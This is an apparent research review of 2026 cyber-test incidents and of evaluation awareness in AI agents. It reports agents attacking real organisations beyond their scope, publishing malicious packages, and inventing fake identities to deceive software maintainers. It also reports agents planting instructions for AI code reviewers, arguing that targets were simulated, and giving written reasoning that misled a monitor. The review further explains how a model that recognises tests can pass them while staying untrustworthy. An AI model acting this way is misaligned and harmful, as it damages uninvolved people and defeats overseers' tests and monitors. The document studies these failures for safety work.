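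Research from OpenAI suggests that an agent's behavior depends more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it knows it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well to pass. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect, with the correct purpose and a false one moving its success rate in opposite directions. A security agent might therefore continue if it thinks a test measures its hacking skill, but stop in the same situation if it thinks the test measures its restraint.

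In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a small experiment using a task designed to tempt agents into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, which took a couple of days, "very tentative", and a single task can't establish a general trend. But a change as large as Fable 5.2's would ruin a test if the model worked out the test's purpose for itself.

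### Awareness and attacks in 100 scenarios

In October, AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compared models' awareness with their behaviour in security work. The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and searched the models' reasoning for both kinds of suspicion. One sign of simulation awareness was a model stating, correctly, that the results of its own commands were fabricated.

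| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its command results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The team left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of another set of experiments, which replayed the July incident, because it recognised simulations so often. Its 32% is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report from September, found that the model sometimes justified an attack by saying it was in a simulation. Some of the flaws it pointed out were real, but others were not.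 For example, it suspected that a file was synthetic because it counted 63 characters in the file's fingerprint instead of the correct 64, but the fingerprint did have 64. In a single run, it could describe the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and it attacked targets that it had called probably real.

The belief in a simulation may have caused some of the attacks or been an excuse for them. Souly and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise in attacks from earlier OpenAI models was due to simulation awareness. They still count the attacks as failures because the targets, real or not, were outside the scope of the exercise.

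Mythos 5 attacked most often but seldom said that its command results were fabricated. It did wonder whether websites such as the code-sharing service GitHub were copies. In one excerpt, it took a valid security certificate as proof that it had reached the real GitHub. In another, it listed the certificate among the things it thought were simulated. Because the model can interpret the same evidence either way, making a test slightly more realistic may not determine whether the model believes it is real.

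Suspicion of an alignment test was associated with fewer attacks. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, although when the researchers asked it afterwards, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. Later Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often and attacked far less. In the replays of the July incident, the team also noticed that Opus 5.5 showed more of this suspicion than earlier Claude models, and that the suspicion generally led models not to attack. But a low attack rate can have other causes. GPT-5.5 also scored 0%, and it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not completing attacks.

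### Why newer Claude models behave better

Anthropic's hypothesis is that better training might explain some of the improvement. In a September assessment of earlier incidents, it reported that motivated reasoning had generally declined across its released models, with the lowest rates in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced motivated reasoning on a test it had kept out of training.

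AISI thinks the newer models may be better at recognising alignment tests, and says it cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the two organisations. Both explanations could be partly true, and they may be hard to separate even in principle. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work suggesting that models can become safer by learning about evaluations during training, even if they never say they suspect they are being tested. Alignment exercises might therefore both improve a model's judgement and teach it what alignment tests look like.

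Measured rates of harmful behaviour depend heavily on the test set-up. In Anthropic's imitation of the incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something seriously harmful about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's 100 scenarios, the same two models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% and 0.3% of runs. The scenarios and measures differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. In Anthropic's imitation, the newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the 30% figure could overstate how often they would do so in real use. AISI's figures could be too low if the models suspected an alignment test.

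Since then, Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness affects what its models choose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results. In audits of Mythos 5.2, a grader found internal evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of which way those choices went or by how much. The direction and size matter because a model that refuses a dangerous request a little more firmly during a test poses a different problem from one that holds off on an attack because it is being tested.

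Researchers could try to settle the question by keeping the model the same and changing what it believes. They could tell Opus 5.5 that an exercise measured only its hacking ability, or suppress the internal patterns associated with alignment tests, and see whether attacks returned. They would also need to suppress unrelated patterns for comparison, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, in case any tampering with the model changed its behaviour. Anthropic could also train two otherwise similar models, one with the extra alignment exercises and one without, and compare them in runs where they were equally suspicious that they were being tested. AISI could not do this alone because it has little information about how Anthropic trains its models.

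Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in the 300 existing runs, including any in which it wrote nothing about an alignment test. If there were many such runs, and the model didn't suspect a test in them, they would also support the training explanation. But models can recognise a test without saying so, so someone would have to check the model's internal activity before concluding that it suspected nothing.

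Observing the model in real use would give the most direct answer. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison suggests finding decisions in real work that resemble those in the test and checking whether the model makes them the same way. For security work, this would require many sessions, because serious misconduct is probably rare. Reviewers would also need to know exactly what each customer had authorised. For now, Anthropic's training experiment is decent evidence that something about the models improved, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in attacks that improvement explains.

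### What a pass is worth

A made-up example shows how much it matters whether a model recognises a test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would abuse cyber access. Suppose also that such a model always passes a test it recognises and always fails one it doesn't, and that a trustworthy model always passes.

If 100 of 1,000 models in this position would abuse their access, a model picked at random has a 10% chance of being bad. If the bad models recognise 30% of tests, 30 of them pass along with all 900 good ones, and the chance that a passing model is bad falls to 30 out of 930, or about 3%. If they recognise 95% of tests, 95 of them pass, and the chance is 95 out of 995, or about 9.5%, barely below the original 10%. In general, if bad models recognise a fraction *r* of tests, the chance after one pass is 0.1*r* / (0.1*r* + 0.9).

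More tests usually don't solve this, because a model that has learned to spot one will probably spot the rest. Tests from the same simulator share the same flaws, and tests written from the same template present similar temptations. If recognition were independent for each test, only about eight of the 100 bad models would recognise all of 50 tests, and the chance that a model with 50 passes was bad would fall below 1%. In the extreme case where 95 of the bad models recognise the whole family of tests, that chance stays at 9.5% after 50 passes or 5,000.

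Passing one test of an unrelated kind would then be stronger evidence than passing thousands more copies of the old ones. If bad models recognised only 30% of the new kind, independently of whether they recognised the old ones, a single pass would lower the chance that the model is bad from 9.5% to about 3%.

The example optimistically assumes that a bad model always misbehaves when it doesn't recognise the test. If it instead misbehaves in only one unrecognised test out of ten, because it is waiting for a good opportunity, then with 30% recognition 93 of the 100 bad models pass, and the chance that a model is bad after one pass is about 9.4%. Misbehaving rarely therefore hides a bad model nearly as well as recognising the test does. Repeated tests make it more likely to be caught, if it doesn't recognise them.

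A similar calculation applies to Opus 5.5. If its 300 runs had been independent, finding no attacks would make a true attack rate above about 1% unlikely. But the runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, all from the same simulator, so the limit applies mainly to the model's behaviour in that simulator. A tester may also decide that a pass would mean too little to report. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

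### Why security work is a hard case

Security exercises are built to look like real targets, and a good cyber range has simulated employees, email and old software. Real networks also contain systems that look artificial. Companies keep spare copies of their systems filled with invented customers, and some set up honeypots, which are decoy machines made easy to break into so that defenders can watch intruders. An agent on an authorised job for a real client may find a weak server with a placeholder name and no sign of who uses it. The server could be a decoy, a forgotten test machine or a supplier's working system, and the agent might be unable to tell which from the network alone.

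Mistaking a real network for a practice one is worse than the reverse, because the agent may damage the systems of people who never agreed to a test, rather than just waste some time. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, accordingly says Claude should act as if the consequences may be real, in a passage that cheema quotes. GPT-6 Astra often stated much the same rule in AISI's tests, but it sometimes attacked anyway.

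Security work should make alignment tests easier to disguise in one respect. A request to sabotage safety research stands out because ordinary users don't make it, but approved security customers ask for attacks every day. Testers could start from real customer jobs, as AISI did with its staff's coding sessions, and add a forbidden target alongside the permitted one. If the task itself made the model suspect a test, it would have the same suspicion in real work.

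Testers cannot let the agent attack a real outsider to see whether it will. They have to simulate the situation, and a capable model can check the simulation for mistakes before it decides what to do. A scheming model would have good reason to check carefully and to attack only when it was sure that the target was real. A reckless model might attack because it had concluded too quickly that the target was fake. The same test could therefore make the scheming model look safer than it is and the reckless model look worse, so a single score for "misbehaviour" would be a poor way to compare them.

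Few published measurements of evaluation awareness cover offensive security work. The 0.3% rate of unstated suspicion in Mythos Preview came from ordinary coding. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness during internal use of its coding agent. Until the incidents of 2026, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no intended solution within its scope. It has since added such a test.

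Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Clean results should be interpreted in light of how recognisable the test was, and Li and colleagues propose publishing a measure of this alongside each test's results. OpenAI's finding that GPT‑6 Cyber went out of scope in only 0.07% of runs, for example, is much more reassuring if the model rarely recognised the test than if it nearly always did.

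## Authorisation and scope in Anthropic's four incidents

An agent that recognises a server as real still doesn't know whether it is allowed to attack it. Permission has to come from the server's owner, who normally gives it in advance by agreeing a scope, meaning the systems, accounts and actions that the test covers. An agent can't work out the scope by exploring the network, because a stranger's machine may be as easy to reach as the client's.

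Whether a target is real and whether the agent may attack it are therefore separate questions. A tester with a bank's written consent may attack its live payment system, but attacking a practice server breaks the rules if the organisers of the exercise have put it off limits. An agent can go wrong by deciding that nothing around it is real, or by assuming that anything it can reach is part of the job. In 2026 Claude models made both mistakes and broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on 30 July, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September.

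### What the models had been told

All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for Anthropic. The prompts described a fictional scenario, told the model that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. A misconfiguration had actually left the internet open, and Anthropic says neither company knew. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that in the UK institute's July test of Mythos 5, by contrast, the testers had switched internet access on deliberately. The models in the four incidents had kept their ordinary safety training but ran without cyber classifiers, as is usual in tests of ability.

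The statement "You do not have internet access" describes the environment but doesn't tell a model what to do if it finds a working connection. The model could conclude either that the statement is false or that the internet it has found is fake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, an instruction that still applies if the model finds a connection.

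The models also tended to stray when they were stuck. In three of the incidents, the model looked elsewhere after its assigned target became unreachable or hundreds of steps of attacks on it had failed. Anthropic isn't sure whether the route Mythos 5 took was the intended solution.

Anthropic started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within two days. By the end of July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, while gathering material for outside investigators, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which included the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found nothing else as severe.

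### The four incidents

Claude Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. About 30 actions in, it found credentials that happened to give it a connection to the real internet. It soon decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, and wait for the fictional company to install it. It spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account, and even searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the package, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the model was preparing another when the session timed out.

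Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself not to worry, partly because the computers around it correctly gave the year as 2026, which the model took as a sign that the environment was staged.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model had already taken about 1,800 actions against the right target without finding the flag. It then came across the real company's web application, downloaded its users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. The model made the same mistake about the company in three other runs of the test. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents it had found by then.

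The third model was an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. When its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, the model went looking for it and reached the public internet. It tested whether the internet was real, decided that it was a sealed replica, and assumed some neighbouring machines were targets set up for other players. It broke into one of them, downloaded files and installed a script that let it control the machine remotely. About 200 actions after the break-in, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

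The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, realised the task was now impossible and tried to abort. The abort command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the software running the test. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it found a stranger's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. It stopped when it reached its token limit.

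### Anthropic's change of view

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they encountered were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped. By the end of August, it blamed motivated reasoning and recklessness as well as the set-up.

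Anthropic withdrew its July verdict in the September assessment. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. After the July verdict, its researchers paused the recorded sessions at many points to ask the model questions. They also used resampling, which means rerunning a model from a point in a recorded session, often after editing what it has just seen, to see what changes its behaviour.

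### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was on the real internet. They showed fresh copies of the model each command result from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, after about 1% of its actions. It treated the result as part of the simulation after 72% of its actions and ignored the question after the other 27%.

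This comparison probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies had not read in a prompt that there was no internet, and a well-made simulation should return realistic results, so an honest reasoner who trusted the prompt would also have called fewer than 79% of them real. But it is hard to explain a fall to 1% that way, especially in a model that had started looking for cryptocurrency to complete a training exercise.

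A better test is whether the belief affected what the model did. Anthropic reran the session from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate details. The model then said its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, the same as before. Adding signs that the system was fake didn't change its actions either. In one rerun, it wrote that the registry looked like the real one or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

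The researchers' only successful intervention was to insert a line stating outright that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. In reruns with this line, Mythos 5 never went through with its original route to publishing the package, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

The researchers also inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that it should not touch any others. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model sessions, and suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction.

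This is discouraging for anyone who plans to state the scope once at the start of a prompt and leave an agent to work for a day. But in these reruns, the model received the reminder when it was already carrying out a plan that violated the scope. Stating the scope at the start might have kept the plan from forming, and Anthropic thought in July that clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. The reruns can't show whether this is true, because they all begin partway through a session that has already gone wrong.

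When questioned, Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. It did so in up to 88% of its answers shortly after committing to the plan. The figure was about 15% by the 250th action and near zero when the model published the package some 1,150 actions later, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. When the model acknowledged a chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or cut back its plan.

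### How much credit the research model deserves for stopping

The research model considered more seriously whether its environment was real, but it also interpreted the evidence in its own favour. Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of the evidence it had gathered while testing whether the internet was real pointed to a real one, while the model itself had judged that 31% did. When Anthropic reran this period, the model concluded 75% of the time that the internet was simulated. Unlike Mythos 5, it always admitted at least some bias when challenged, and in 28% of its answers it reversed its conclusion and said the environment was real.

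The researchers then reran the session from the moment the model had recognised the real company, giving it up to ten further actions. It backed off in 5.5% of reruns. The decision that had reassured Anthropic in July was therefore mostly luck, at least at that moment. The model never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always did when they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

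The model's chance of eventually stopping depends on whether its decisions are independent. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping within 200 actions. But a model that has explained away one warning may explain away the next for the same reason, and then it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which description is closer to the truth.

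The same model was willing to give up when the researchers added an instruction saying it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. When they reran it from the point where its target had gone down, it quit within four turns every time. It quit within ten turns 40% of the time when they reran it from its later deliberation about the internet. Together with Opus 4.6's eight attempts to abort, this suggests that part of the danger came from giving the model an impossible task and no working way to quit.

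### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote plainly that it had found a real website with real users. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. It usually explained the authorisation by saying that the company had some arrangement with the organisers, because the site was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name.

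This explains why further evidence that the system was real had no effect on the model. Anthropic reran the session under four conditions, starting from around the point where the model found the site, and recorded what the model did to the real company's system.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get round a login |
|---|---|---|
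| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

With the notice in place, the model left the company's system alone in most reruns and almost never took the more aggressive actions, though it still read pages or data in about a fifth. The operator's message ended the attack completely. So Opus 4.7 mostly respected a prohibition when it saw one, but it didn't look for one. It questioned who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked exactly who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it didn't have permission.

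Another of its answers shows why Anthropic calls this reckless. Asked what the system was, Opus 4.7 gave an average probability of 47% that it belonged to a real company working with the organisers and 27% that it was built for the exercise. That left about 25% for a real company with no connection to the exercise. The researchers inserted these questions later, and the model was not asked them during the attack. Still, a human tester who thought there was a one-in-four chance of attacking an unrelated company would be expected to call the client before deleting anyone's account.

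The early Opus 4.6 seems to have made a similar assumption with less thought. It never described its surroundings as a simulation and never raised authorisation in its reasoning. In about 1% of its reasoning steps, it considered that a machine might belong to someone unrelated, but it carried on.

A developer who measured only simulation awareness would have missed half the problem with all these models. Telling Opus 4.7 that its target was real would have made no difference, because it had already identified the target as real.

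### Newer models in the same situations

Anthropic also reran the recorded sessions with the same and other models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. At the point where the research model had started attacking its target's neighbours, Mythos 5.1 held back about three-quarters of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did. Each rerun covered only one turn, and the newer models were continuing a session in which another model had already gone wrong.

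Anthropic's fully simulated version of the incidents avoids this problem by starting each session afresh. The task could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

On these figures, the newer models look much better than Mythos 5, but not better than the models before it. Opus 4.6 scored 21%, and Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company four times, scored 22%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 12%. Mythos 5 was an outlier, and the drop from its 82% to about 30% is mostly a return to the earlier range.

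Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates. Another model simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which probably made the rates higher than a fixed test would. Some messages from simulated people may have read like a language model's writing, in which case the tested models were right to conclude that those messages were fake. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear authorisation. In 24% of its harmful runs in this simulation, Mythos 5 described the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors.

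Anthropic believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Its own results cast some doubt on this, because models evidently sometimes try to cross a boundary without being told to attack anything. In simulated software and data engineering jobs that the model could complete only by crossing a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, so the newer models do better on this test than all their predecessors.

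### A possible cause in training

Anthropic could not find a single cause for the motivated reasoning in Mythos 5. Milder forms appeared in about 2 to 3% of training episodes for most of the models it checked, and they did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the idea that training was steadily rewarding them. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards believing they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because in training this is so often true. In one family of simulated computer tasks, Mythos 5 used this belief to excuse reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying with a colleague's credit card.

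Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably made things worse. It had trained two. The first practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and it earned a reward only by accepting failure. The second skipped these exercises, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. On a ten-point scale of motivated reasoning, where lower is better, the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and a comparison version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8.

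### Recklessness or something hidden

Anthropic concludes that the models were reckless and reasoned with a bias, but had no goals beyond the assigned task and did not try to evade oversight. The claim about goals looks well supported. Mythos 5 had hours on the open internet and working credentials for a security firm's database, and every step Anthropic describes was an attempt to reach the flag. It looked for money only to pay for a phone number. No transcript could rule out that a scheming model was waiting for a better opportunity, but a model that wanted to stay unnoticed would have had little reason to publish malware where security firms routinely look for it.

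The part about oversight is less certain. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. But concealment can also mean misreporting one's reasons, and some of the evidence suggests that this happened. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. Its answers under pressure contradicted each other, so some can't have been honest reports of a settled belief.

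The researchers also examined Mythos 5's internal activity. They used an activation verbaliser, as they had with Mythos Preview, on the 234 actions where Mythos 5 had explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them (19%), the verbaliser's description included a sign that the environment was real, though the surrounding text included none. A second tool found slightly more internal activity associated with words like "probably" and "perhaps" in sentences that called the environment simulated than in comparable text (11.6% against 8.2%). In 4% of the answers where Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, the verbaliser repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing".

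None of this is strong evidence. Verbalisers invent details, and "building a justification" may just describe a passage where the model argued that it should continue. The wording of a question changed the answers in other ways too, so a "private" question may have prompted more speculation without revealing a hidden belief. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and treats the internal evidence as weakly suggestive.

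Mythos 5 most likely had doubts but did not follow them up because doing so would have ended the task. That falls short of a deliberate lie, but the difference matters less to a supervisor than it might seem, because the written reasoning would be misleading in either case. It did mislead one of Anthropic's monitors when the company tested that monitor on the transcript.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that a harmful action alone can't establish misalignment, and that investigators who look closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic's investigators instead started with a benign explanation, taken largely from the models' own accounts, and found it less convincing with each experiment.

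Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The initial term was eight weeks from September, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, METR had asked for this kind of access, along with the ability to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour. METR wanted investigators to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. It warned that this could take weeks or months.

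METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by early December. In October, its staff published a separate assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so it doesn't independently check Anthropic's account of what the models did. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders check its reading of that session, but has withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations that the models attacked.

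## Deception of outsiders in the UK institute's test

In July 2026, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and the agent that strayed furthest spent much of its effort lying to people. The models in Anthropic's four incidents mostly attacked machines, and testers had wrongly told them that they had no internet access.

### What the agents did

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI tested seven models on the two ranges, in a total of 122 runs. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

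Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and the other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, so one bad run may have made others more likely. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

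In the worst run, Mythos 5 had to break into a small test network. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the model first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed that a machine on the network contacted GitHub, and concluded that the machine was downloading software from there. This suggested a supply-chain attack, in which the model would insert malicious code into that software and the machine would install it. The model searched GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise and chose one whose developer had no connection to AISI.

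Mythos 5 opened an account and proposed a change with malicious code in it to a software project. Posing as a human user, it emailed the maintainers, who decide which changes go into the project. An outside developer opened some of the model's other code in a sandbox and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 responded by inventing a second person, who vouched for the change by email and in the public discussion. XenoSpectrum reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix them while trying to add the malicious code again. The model also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. A maintainer refused the change, and Mythos 5 was still arguing for it when it ran out of tokens.

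Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding assistants to run malicious code. Anthropic examined the eight other runs in which the model had strayed. According to XenoSpectrum, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of them. In five, it expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. It also published a fake payment page and tried to log in to a real developer's account.

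AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The maintainer and the stranger who tested the code both happened to be careful, but many small projects have one overworked maintainer and no outsiders who test the code.

### Deception without scheming

Mythos 5 lied repeatedly, but according to AISI it did so to complete the challenge it had been set. This differs from scheming because the model lied to bystanders rather than to the people responsible for it.

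In this incident, Mythos 5 showed some of the abilities that scheming requires. Without anyone suggesting it, the model kept up a false identity, explained itself when challenged and tidied the record afterwards. It did not do this very well, since two people recognised the deception and the model persisted after the first warning, when a patient schemer would have dropped the plan. AISI writes that it had never seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

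### AISI's account of the causes

AISI thinks the agent acted as it did because it kept looking for a way to complete a hard task. AISI had mistakenly made some runs harder by forbidding the use of a network that the intended solution needed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these faulty instructions. So the model often broke an explicit rule as well as going beyond what the instructions covered. But the mistake can't fully explain this, because AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

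AISI also hadn't told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. It says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Professional testers sometimes impersonate people if the client has agreed to it, so an agent could understandably have thought that some deception was allowed. Deceiving someone who had nothing to do with the exercise is much harder to excuse.

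AISI accepts that its own choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It had no live monitoring designed for the exercise and noticed the problem only through general security checks. It has since tightened internet access and added live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI also warns that it saw few events, under very specific conditions, and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere. In August, it did not know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

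AISI stresses that the public cannot get the models in this configuration, but that is less reassuring when it comes to cyber-permissive access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that members of Project Glasswing received Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into Claude Fable 5. An approved defender who connected that model to the internet would have nearly reproduced AISI's set-up.

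### Replaying the attack

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues published an investigation of what Mythos 5 had understood and whether that understanding mattered. When an agent session grows too long for a model to handle, the model routinely writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change, and edited it.

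The researchers first removed misleading language, for example by changing "personas" to "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers' accounts had existed long before the exercise, that the accounts were outside the authorised targets, and that nothing in the test network used the software, so the attack would not lead to the flag. Each clarification put the model in the same position as if it had learned the fact earlier and written it down.

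From each edited summary, the researchers either let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope. A simulator without internet access made up the results of the model's commands. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. They counted a run as an attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer.

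After about four clarifications on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But its behaviour didn't change, and it still attacked in every run with all 16 clarifications in place.

The researchers then added a section with a heading that told the model not to attack. The section also told it to undo what it had already done to the maintainers. Mythos 5 then attacked in 3 of 25 runs, a large improvement, which suggests that giving the model instructions works much better than giving it facts. In Anthropic's reruns, a prohibition also stopped Claude Opus 4.7 after further evidence that the business was real had not.

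Järviniemi and colleagues still find the three attacks concerning, although they note that scope instructions would usually come from the developer or user, not from a summary. The summary still listed the next steps of the attack, so it contradicted itself. With only 25 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Even 3% would be too high for a security firm whose agents did hundreds of jobs a year.

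### Other models in the same position

The main comparison covered seven models. Six of them (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test.

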